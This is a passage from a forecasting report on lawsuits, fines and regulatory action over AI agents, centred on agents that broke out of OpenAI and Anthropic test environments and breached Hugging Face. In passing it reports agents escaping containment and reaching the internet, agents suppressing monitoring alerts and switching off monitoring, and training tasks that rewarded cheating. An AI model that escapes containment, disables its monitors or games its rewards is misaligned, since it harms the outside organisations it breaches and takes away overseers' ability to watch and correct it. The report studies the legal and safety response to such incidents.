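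Laplace's rule offers a check, because agents have already led to some lawsuits. If *S* events occurred in a fixed period *T*, Sevilla and Erdil put the chance of none in the next *t* at (1 + *t*/*T*)^−(*S* + 1). In October 2024, about 26 months ago, Anthropic began letting developers use a model that operates a computer. Plaintiffs have since filed at least four lawsuits over what agents did: Amazon's against Perplexity, LASST's, California's, and the nonprofits' suit against five AI companies. With *S* = 4 and *T* = 26 months, the chance of another within 12 months is about 85%.

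But three of those four suits rely at least partly on the same breach. Counting two separate disputes instead of four lawsuits lowers the estimate to 68%. The higher figure is reasonable for "another lawsuit", including one more about Hugging Face. For a lawsuit over a new dispute, the incident model's 19% to 51% is probably more accurate than 68%, because 26 months is a short record and one of the two disputes was over access to a shop, not an accident.

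### Combining several forums

A forecaster may want the chance that any one of several courts or authorities acts. If forum *j* acts with probability *pⱼ*, and the forums are independent, the chance that at least one acts is

1 − ∏(1 − *pⱼ*)

They aren't independent. One breach set off lawsuits by LASST and California, an FTC investigation and questions from Brussels, all within about four months.

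Treating the forums as independent can mislead, as a made-up example shows. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a major breach next year, and each of four forums has a 50% chance of acting if it happens and no chance otherwise. Each forum then has a 20% chance of acting overall, and the formula gives a 1 − 0.8⁴ = 59% chance that at least one acts. The correct figure is 0.4 × (1 − 0.5⁴) = 37.5%, because there is a 60% chance of no breach to act on. The chance that all four act is 2.5%, about 16 times what independence would imply. Legal actions over agents will therefore tend to come in clusters, and six months without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

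### What the lags implied on 1 January 2025

A backtest applies a method to an earlier date, using only what people could have known then. The event here is the first lawsuit over what an AI agent did. Amazon's November 2025 suit against Perplexity meets that description. If the agent must also have escaped its developer's control, the first known suit is the one LASST filed in September 2026.

| Method | Forecast available on 1 January 2025 | Result |
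|---|---|---|
| Adoption lag | Late 2031 (trading), 2032 (robo-advice) or 2046 (credit scoring); already due (self-driving cars) | Useless |
| Rule lag | First AI Act fine on a model provider in October 2028; no date for a lawsuit | Missed both suits |
| Incident lag | A suit 46 days to two years after a serious incident, with no date for the incident | Right for LASST, at 80 days |
| Laplace's rule for time | More than 80% within a year | Right for Amazon, by luck |

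The adoption lags are counted from October 2024. The first three are far too long, partly because they measure the time to a penalty or settlement, which comes later than a lawsuit. Oscar Nilsson's suit over a self-driving car is a better comparison, but its adoption lag was negative. A forecaster who used all four technologies would have had a range starting before October 2024 and ending in the 2040s.

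The rule lag failed because it assumes claimants wait for a new law, but Amazon, LASST and California all sued under older ones. The October 2028 date may still be about right for the AI Act.

A forecaster using the incident lag would have correctly predicted how quickly a lawsuit follows a notorious accident, but not when the accident would happen. The incident model needed a figure for *r* to produce a date, and the agent registry didn't exist yet. Even with today's figures of 0.6 incidents a month and 3%, the model would have given LASST's suit only about a 31% chance by the end of September 2026. The 3% also comes from the breach itself, so a forecaster couldn't have used it beforehand.

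Laplace's rule gives a high chance to almost any event that has only recently become possible. Agents had been on sale for little more than two months when it was applied to Amazon's suit. It did well there because anyone can file a complaint at any time, but it does badly on the AI Act fine because a penalty has to wait for an investigation.

The backtest also makes the incident lag look better than a real test would. Anyone choosing comparison cases in December 2026 already knows how things turned out, and is likely to think of Nilsson before Cherry, who sued over an Amoco credit card.

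### Estimates for the next firsts

The ranges in the next table are this report's own estimates, as of 6 December 2026. Each range probably contains the best single probability. The estimates are based on the pooled lags, adjusted for the facts of each case. These adjustments are matters of judgement and could easily be wrong. The right-hand column gives estimates from other reference classes or methods.

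| Event | Estimate | Other reference classes or methods |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission opens AI Act proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 31 January 2027 | 50–70% | Laplace's rule: 31% |
| The same by 31 December 2027 | 80–90% | Laplace's rule: 76% |
| First AI Act fine on a general-purpose model provider by 31 December 2027 | 5–15% | Six digital laws: 33%; three EU laws: 67% |
| The same by 31 December 2028 | 35–55% | Six digital laws: 67%; nine laws: 78% |
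| Ruling on whether California's claims against OpenAI may proceed, by 30 June 2027 | 40–60% | Pace of California's Amazon case: May or June 2027 |
| The same by 31 December 2027 | 70–85% | Pace of the Workday case: late 2027 or 2028 |
| Publicly reported damages award against any company for an agent's act by 31 December 2027 | 10–30% | Incident model: 5% with 0.6 incidents a month, 14% with two |
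| The same against a frontier lab | 1–4% | The Tesla crash: 75 months to a verdict |
| Financial regulator's penalty over the conduct of an agent built on a language model by 31 December 2027 | 2–6% | Share of penalties within 13 months of the conduct: 14% of the full pool, 25% of accidents |
| Financial regulator's penalty over a false claim about such an agent by 31 December 2027 | 10–25% | First Marketing Rule penalty: nine months after the rule applied |

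The estimate for formal proceedings by the end of January is above what Laplace's rule gives because of the Bloomberg report that Stanciuc relays. Three things keep it from being higher. The holidays take up two of the eight weeks, the testing exemption is still in dispute, and the Commission loses little by waiting because it can keep using its investigative powers without opening proceedings.

The probability of a fine by the end of 2028 is close to 50%. The adjusted version of Laplace's rule gives 25/(26 + 4 + 25) = 45%. The unadjusted classes give higher estimates, but the testing exemption is a better defence than Apple or X had, and the Commission could accept commitments from the companies instead of fining them. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the EU's Court of Justice can also cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

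The closest comparison for the California ruling is the state's price-fixing suit against Amazon, which has the same plaintiff and the same court. Bonta filed that suit in September 2022, and on 30 March 2023 the court rejected Amazon's attempt to have it dismissed, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Court Decision Denying Amazon’s Attempt to Evade Responsibility* (2023). A similar wait of six to seven months would put the OpenAI ruling in May or June 2027. One case is very little to base an estimate on, and there may never be a ruling, because OpenAI could settle or answer the complaint without challenging it first. The estimate counts a ruling for either side. If there is a ruling, at least one of the state's claims will probably survive (80–90%), because California doesn't have LASST's problem with standing.

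The Amazon case is due to go to trial in January 2027, more than four years after the complaint, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026). At that pace, OpenAI's trial would begin in early 2031, so any payment to California before 2028 would almost certainly come from a settlement.

A damages award against a frontier lab is unlikely by the end of 2027 because neither LASST nor California is asking for damages. Somebody would have to file a new case and win it within 13 months. An award against a deployer is easier to win, since a customer could sue over an agent's mistake in small-claims court, as Jake Moffatt did over Air Canada's chatbot. The incident model's figures rest on a guess that one lawsuit in five ends in an award. They also leave out small claims that never reach an incident database, so the estimate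 here is higher than the model's.

The financial estimate covers only agents built on a language model because regulators already fine firms over ordinary trading programs. No regulator had announced a penalty over such an agent by 6 December. Only two of the 14 pooled cases finished within 13 months, so a penalty for harmful conduct would be unlikely in that time even if the conduct ended today and a penalty were certain to follow. A false claim is more likely to produce the first financial penalty, for the same reasons that disclosure cases came first in robo-advice.

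### Ranking forums and sectors

The next table ranks forums by how likely they are, by the end of 2027, to order a company to pay over something an agent did. The estimates include settlements that an authority or court approves, but not penalties purely for marketing.

| Forum | Estimate | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| US state attorneys general | 15–30% | California has already sued and could settle |
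| Courts and small-claims tribunals, against deployers | 10–30% | Cheap and fast, though easy to overlook |
| European data-protection authorities | 5–15% | They already fine companies over automated decisions |
| European Commission | 3–10% | No proceedings yet, and a fine might not concern an agent |
| Financial regulators | 2–6% | Good records, but no known incident |
| FTC | 1–5% | It usually can't collect a penalty for a first breach |
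| Courts, in damages suits against frontier labs | 1–4% | No suitable case known |

Civil courts would rank first by how soon a case is filed. The Commission would rank higher if the deadline were the end of 2028, and the FTC would rank higher if marketing penalties counted.

These estimates also help answer the earlier sample question of whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google will have to pay at least $100,000 over an agent's act in 2027. Combining the midpoints for state attorneys general, the Commission, the FTC and damages suits against labs gives about 31% if the four outcomes are independent. But they depend on the same few incidents, and some of the state settlements would be with other companies, so 20–30% is more realistic.

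Shops and travel companies that deploy AI agents will probably face the first small awards, because their agents deal with the public and a wrong booking is easy to prove. The first large penalty over conduct is most likely in hiring or lending, because of discrimination law. Software companies have had many of the publicised accidents but are less likely to be first, because the victim is often the company that deployed the agent, as at PocketOS.

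Health care and banking could overtake hiring and lending because of licensing law. EconoTimes' *California Agency Considers Court Action Against Companies That Violate State Rules* (2026) reports that Rohit Chopra, who runs California's Business and Consumer Services Agency, is considering court action and has said of licensing, "There is no AI exception". The agency is examining whether companies' use of new technology amounts to providing medical or other professional services without a licence. In such a case, the state might only have to show what the agent did and that nobody held the licence for it, so it could act before a patient is harmed. Chopra hasn't named a company, so this is more a reason to watch the sector than a sign that a case is close. Investment advice ranks below all of these for penalties over conduct, because cases there have mostly been about disclosure.

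## How first cases change safety practice

A first penalty or judgment binds only the company it names. Other companies change their safety practices only if they expect the same treatment, or if a court, regulator or insurer demands changes from them because of the case. Each of these has happened in other industries, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Courts can demand more than the industry does

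In March 1928 two coal barges sank in a gale off New Jersey. The tugs towing them had no working radio receivers, so their masters missed forecasts that would have sent them into harbour. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts ultimately decide what care requires.

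Under this rule, a lab couldn't defend itself by showing that its competitors tested models the same way. A claimant would still have to identify a precaution as practical as the radio, and OpenAI's monitoring is a candidate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI could answer that the same system wasn't available in July because it improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation. Anthropic would have less of an excuse for its own break-ins, because nobody had checked that the test machines were offline.

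The rule may also reach deployers. *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote for its clients, says that two disclosures in nine days don't establish an industry pattern but do make the risk "no longer hypothetical". A company that reads this and then gives an agent broad access will struggle to argue that an accident was unforeseeable.

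But *The T.J. Hooper* was a negligence case that went to judgment, and neither LASST nor California has sued OpenAI for negligence. An AI equivalent would probably have to come from a victim seeking damages, and there is no known case of that kind against a frontier lab.

### Orders that other companies copy

Most cases settle before a judge rules on what care was required. Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014) that settlements can guide companies much as court rulings do. The FTC had policed privacy since the late 1990s, and nearly every case had settled, yet other companies' lawyers read the orders to learn what the commission expected.

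One such order came after an employee of the drug maker Eli Lilly e-mailed 669 people who had signed up for reminders about taking Prozac, and put all their addresses in the "To" line. That was in June 2001. Lilly's 2002 settlement with the FTC required it to run a security programme with named staff in charge, risk assessments and annual reviews. Later that year the FTC required Microsoft to run a similar programme for its Passport login service, with an independent check every two years, even though it hadn't found a breach there. Versions of these terms appeared in FTC orders for years afterwards.

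Safety changes should spread faster among AI labs because there are so few of them. The nonprofits' complaint of 12 November, filed by Platkin LLP, names OpenAI and four other companies. Lawyers at those four would study any order against OpenAI the day it came out.

An order on safety testing would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it required reasonable data security without explaining what that meant. An order to "test safely" would have the same fault. A judge could enforce an order requiring staff to pause a test within 30 minutes of a serious alert unless they can show it's a false alarm. OpenAI already expects its staff to do that.

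### What followed Knight Capital

Two days after faulty software nearly bankrupted Knight Capital in August 2012, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, told her staff to speed up a rule on the reliability of market systems. The SEC held a public meeting on trading technology that October. In November 2014 it adopted the rule, Regulation SCI, which requires exchanges, clearing houses and large trading venues to test their systems, report failures and conduct a yearly review of their controls.

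In March 2015 FINRA published recommended practices for brokers that use algorithmic trading, including code reviews, testing and a quick way to switch an algorithm off. Since January 2017 the people mainly responsible for designing trading algorithms at FINRA's member firms have had to register, as traders do. The SEC used the Market Access Rule again in 2015, fining Goldman Sachs $7 million over about 16,000 mispriced options orders.

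Much of this would have happened without Knight's accident. SEC staff were already working on the rule that Schapiro told them to speed up, and it built on a voluntary programme from 1989. The Market Access Rule dated from 2010. In Europe, the Commission had proposed binding controls on algorithmic trading in October 2011, and regulators had issued guidelines in February 2012. The accident probably brought some measures forward and gave examiners a list of mistakes to look for.

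Regulation SCI also didn't cover ordinary brokers' order routers, such as the one that ruined Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

It's hard to show that Knight's example made trading safer. Goldman sent its mispriced orders on 20 August 2013, a year after Knight's failure became widely known among brokers but two months before Knight's penalty. No study seems to isolate the penalty's effect on the accident rate at other firms.

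Regulatory inspections are more likely to change safety practice at AI labs in Europe than in the United States. The SEC and FINRA could visit a broker's office and ask about its code. The EU's AI Office has somewhat similar powers over general-purpose models, while California's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI and then sue it.

### Insurers

Insurers can respond to a first case by charging more, refusing to cover the risk, or requiring customers to take precautions. So far they have mostly excluded AI risks. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which rules out claims arising from almost any use of AI. Verisk, which writes standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Both came before the breach of Hugging Face, so neither was a response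 to it.

According to Gartner (2026), insurers are also selling separate AI policies that can cover chatbot errors, discrimination claims and some physical damage caused by agents. Gartner predicts that by 2030 insurers will insist on strong risk controls, raising companies' security and governance controls by 60%. It doesn't explain how to measure that increase, and its prediction about "death by AI" claims is a reason for caution.

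Insurers have improved security before. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many refused to cover companies that let staff log in with only a password. But they had thousands of claims to learn from, while an insurer pricing the risk of another breach like Hugging Face's has almost none. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the data, or the incentive, to make their customers safer.

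Insurance could still matter a lot to deployers. If the supermarket chain Brook needed a spending limit on its purchasing agent to get cover for it, it would set one, even if no court had ruled on the subject. The labs are harder to influence this way. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims because insurers wouldn't offer enough cover. A lab that pays its own claims has a reason to be careful, but it doesn't have an insurer checking its precautions.

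### What fines do to companies that didn't pay them

The best-known measurement comes from Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward's *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (2005), which studied monthly pollution reports from more than 200 American pulp and paper mills. They estimated how a mill's chance of exceeding its limits changed after the state fined that mill and after it fined another. One additional fine cut the violation rate across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Nearly all of that drop came from the regulator's tougher reputation, so mills that hadn't been fined improved too. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect.

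Part of the drop could have happened because the state was also getting stricter in other ways. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) has a cleaner design. From 2009 the American workplace-safety regulator, OSHA, issued a press release when a penalty exceeded a cut-off. Johnson compared compliance among the neighbors of workplaces with penalties just above the cut-off and among the neighbors of those with penalties just below it. One press release improved compliance nearby as much as about 210 extra inspections would have. He thinks employers improved because they worried about how their own workers would react.

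Evidence from securities regulation is less encouraging about what companies change in response. Stephen Brown, Xiaoli Tian and Jennifer Wu Tucker (2018) studied the letters in which the SEC queries a company's published description of its risks. Companies that hadn't received a letter rewrote their descriptions more if the SEC had written to a close rival or to the leader of their industry. This shows that the letters affected other companies' wording, but not that any company reduced a risk.

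The GDPR shows how a new law can lose its effect while companies wait for the first large fine. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and counted the outside technology companies each one shared visitors' data with. The number per site fell by about 15% in the week after the law took effect. By the end of 2018 the number was back to its old level, and France didn't fine Google until January 2019. The websites may have had other reasons to start sharing data with these companies again, so an earlier fine might not have stopped them.

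AI labs resemble the mills in that there are few of them, many are in one state, and each would quickly hear if a neighbour were fined. OSHA's result may also carry over, because AI researchers are hard to replace and some have been publicly critical. The California Attorney General's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of catastrophic loss of control "in the very near term".

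The two-thirds figure doesn't transfer to AI labs, though. The mills' permits set limits, and the mills reported the same pollutants every month, so both the state and the researchers could see violations. No lab has a legal limit on escaped agents or a monthly figure to report. Even with perfect records, a real improvement might be hard to distinguish from luck. Anthropic found three incidents in 141,006 test runs. If that is the true rate and it doesn't change, the next 141,006 runs would still have about a 20% chance of producing one incident or none (e⁻³ × (1 + 3)), which a lab could report as an improvement of at least two-thirds.

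The mills did not respond to sanctions without fines. By 6 December 2026 the labs had received complaints, subpoenas and questions, but no fine over an agent. If labs behave like the mills, most of the deterrent effect hasn't started.

### Objections to relying on early cases

Owen Fiss argued in *Against Settlement* (1984) that a settlement ends the parties' dispute but leaves everyone else without a ruling. Solove and Hartzog's work suggests that settlements can still guide other companies. A 2015 appeals court decision against the hotel company Wyndham supports them only in part. The judges thought the FTC's consent orders did little to tell companies what the law required, but that its published complaints helped to warn them. On that view, California has already given other labs some guidance by describing what it thinks OpenAI did wrong. A settlement would still not decide whether an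 accident during testing is an unfair business practice.

Cases that do reach judgment may be odd ones. George Priest and Benjamin Klein showed why in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Suppose the claimant puts its chance of winning at *P*ₚ, the defendant puts the claimant's chance at *P*_d, the claim is worth *J*, and going to trial costs the two sides *C* more than settling. They go to trial only if

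(*P*ₚ − *P*_d) × *J* > *C*

Suppose a claimant sues a lab for $10 million, and going to trial would add $2 million in costs. If the claimant puts its chance of winning at 90% and the lab puts it at 85%, they disagree by only $500,000 about what the claim is worth, so they will settle. If their estimates are 65% and 40%, they disagree by $2.5 million and go to court. Clear cases therefore settle, and judges see the doubtful ones. A lab also has more at stake than most claimants because a loss would encourage other suits. It will want to settle cases with embarrassing messages and fight those it expects to win, so the first judgment could make labs look more careful than they are.

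Daniel Klerman and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee replied in *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014) that the selection is usually only partial, so changes in how often claimants win can still be informative. That helps once there are many judgments, but there won't be many about agents soon. A better answer for a first case is that a ruling on a legal question applies to later cases even if the dispute behind it was unusual. Forecasters can learn the rule from such a ruling but should be wary of using it to estimate anyone's chances of winning.

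Early cases can also reward companies for paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found that American employers responded to discrimination law by setting up policies and grievance procedures, and that judges later treated having these as evidence of fairness. Knight's case was similar to a small extent, since the SEC counted a badly worded certificate as a violation. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan's findings in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011) were more hopeful. Privacy officers at leading companies told them that the FTC's broad standard had made their employers take privacy more seriously than a checklist would have. But their peers considered these officers the best in the field, so they may not be typical.

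The labs are close to having a paperwork problem. On 28 September OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. OpenAI treats full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in industries such as aviation, as a goal. A regulator who accepted the documents alone wouldn't know whether the safeguards worked, and would do better to ask for the results of attempts to break out. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes such a test, which is much harder to pass with paperwork alone, in which the company's strongest models look for ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet.

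The most serious objection is that liability discourages disclosure. LASST built its complaint largely on OpenAI's own report. Boone (2026) writes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state similarly cites OpenAI's October admission that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring. A company lawyer could reasonably conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

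On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. That disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own test records two days later, and within another day it had found all three of the break-ins it reported that month. The organisations Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed anything, so they might not have found out if OpenAI had stayed silent.

Other fields protect people and companies that disclose or fix their mistakes. In 2001 the SEC took no action against Seaboard over false accounts at a subsidiary, because the company had investigated quickly, reported the problem and cooperated. The SEC also published the criteria it used. American pilots can report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. If they report an inadvertent violation within ten days, the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. California's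 evidence law bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, so fear of admitting a flaw shouldn't stop a company from fixing it.

The best numbers come from hospitals. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about its medical errors and offering compensation when it was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues reported in 2010 that lawsuits then fell from 2.13 to 0.75 a month per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not have caused the whole decline. The results are still evidence that disclosing errors need not lead to more lawsuits.

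Cooperation credit should work for labs, but removing names from incident reports won't, because there are so few labs that everyone would guess which one had reported. There is no sign yet that the lawsuits have silenced OpenAI, which published details of its containment tests in October, after LASST had sued. But a company can publish test results and still withhold its logs, which is roughly what California accuses OpenAI of doing.

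### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed, and when

LASST filed the first lawsuit over the breach on 29 September 2026, so the suit can't have caused any change either lab made in August.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Days from LASST's suit |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month and starts a company-wide security drive | About 5 months before |
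| 28 May | OpenAI publishes a governance framework matched to California and EU law | 124 before |
| By 21 July | OpenAI restricts its research infrastructure | 70 before |
| 23 July | Anthropic stops all cybersecurity evaluations | 68 before |
| By 18 August | OpenAI has paused some training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, tightened isolation and widened monitoring | 42 before |
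| By 26 August | OpenAI is rewriting its rules on who must respond to an incident and who can stop a run | 34 before |
| By 31 August | Anthropic has a tool that blocks escape attempts, and conditions for outside testers | 29 before |
| 28 September | OpenAI proposes safety documents for frontier training | 1 before |
| 23 October | OpenAI describes offline training environments and resumes frontier training | 24 after |
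| 9 November | OpenAI announces Control Room, for tracking and stopping AI workloads | 41 after |
| 18 November | OpenAI reports that it monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools | 50 after |

The events in the first two rows also came before the breach. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the April freeze followed problems with its training environments, including tasks that rewarded cheating. The company flagged over 10% of the environments in use and fixed them before reinstating them. The security drive redirected about 150 product engineers. OpenAI (2026) wrote its May framework to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements, so a statute can change what a lab publishes without any case.

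When OpenAI first announced the breach on 21 July, it accepted that stricter controls would slow research. By 18 August the company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Anthropic's new tool detects when a model probes its test environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved, and tell the model what is off limits. Anthropic had all these measures in place more than ten weeks before the nonprofits named it in their November suit.

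The breach was only one cause of OpenAI's August measures. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which required stronger safeguards whether or not anyone sued. OpenAI told Axios that the August measures weren't simply a reaction to the breach (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

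The early changes came before the filings, so the filings can't have caused them, but fear of a lawsuit could still have played a part. OpenAI's lawyers must have expected one by late July, and the Commission gained its power to fine model providers on 2 August. Companies seldom admit to acting out of fear of liability, so their silence about it proves little.

The three changes after 29 September are better candidates, but two of them look like they were planned earlier. In August, OpenAI had already tightened network isolation and said it was working towards automatic shutdowns for severe problems. The offline environments follow from the tighter isolation, and Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* news page dates to 9 November, probably follows from the work on shutdowns. A few weeks would also have been a short time to build either from scratch.

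The cause of the wider monitoring is harder to identify. In August, OpenAI required monitoring of all tool use by Astra, but only of training and evaluations for somewhat weaker models. By 18 November, the requirement covered every internal use involving tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. OpenAI may have extended it because of LASST, California's subpoena, the agents that had switched off its monitoring, or all three. The state's lawsuit seems more likely to have affected when OpenAI described its safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which sets them out from training to release, appeared two days after California sued, too soon for the company to have built them in response.

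Both labs tightened their testing within six weeks of OpenAI's disclosure, although nobody had sued either of them over an agent's break-in. A notorious accident, a public report and a more dangerous upcoming model were apparently enough to prompt the changes.

### What California's case could add

The lawsuits may matter more for keeping the changes in place. Monitoring that uses a fifth as much computing power as the models it watches will look wasteful after a year without an incident, and OpenAI has already resumed frontier training. The websites that cut their trackers in 2018 had restored them within months. A company can quietly drop a voluntary measure, but dropping one required by an injunction can be expensive. Under California law, each intentional violation of an injunction against unfair competition can cost up to $6,000, and every further day counts as a new violation.

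California is seeking money, including any profits from the violations, and orders that would make OpenAI stop the alleged unlawful practices and end the public nuisance, Xinhua reports. If the orders follow the state's accusations, OpenAI would have to contain its test models securely, monitor them properly and act on signs of escape. It would also have to stop overstating the strength of its safeguards. Most of the testing requirements would make legally binding what OpenAI says it already does. Handing over profits would be new, but it would require calculating how much OpenAI earned from an unsafe test of an unreleased model.

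OpenAI can argue that its new safeguards leave a judge with nothing to order. California can respond by citing the October admission about disabled monitoring, which concerns those safeguards.

| Outcome of California's case | Norm it would set | Who would have to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal because the law doesn't cover testing | Accidents in testing need a new statute | Nobody directly, but other states would hesitate to sue |
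| Settlement with detailed controls | A checklist for isolating and monitoring test models | OpenAI by law, other labs by imitation |
| Judgment on public statements only | Labs must describe their safeguards accurately | OpenAI, though every lab's lawyers would edit its website |
| Judgment on the testing itself | Running dangerous models without adequate containment is unlawful | OpenAI at first, then any company in California if an appeal court publishes a ruling that agrees |

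California trial courts must follow published appellate rulings, but not one another's decisions. Appeals can also undo a norm set by a trial court. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought the state had stretched public nuisance law too far.

A settlement is the most likely of these outcomes to set a norm before 2028, because a trial might not begin until 2031. It would be most useful to other labs if it named the controls and required OpenAI to publish the results of its containment tests. If the settlement were mainly a payment, other labs would learn what an escape costs but little about how to prevent one.

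Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's suit relies on section 1714.46, California's bar on the autonomy defence, to hold OpenAI responsible for what its agents did. If the judge reaches that argument, the ruling could settle for other claimants how far defendants can still argue that a harm was unforeseeable. If LASST loses for lack of standing, the court will not have decided that question, but some reporters will probably still describe the result as a win for the autonomy defence.
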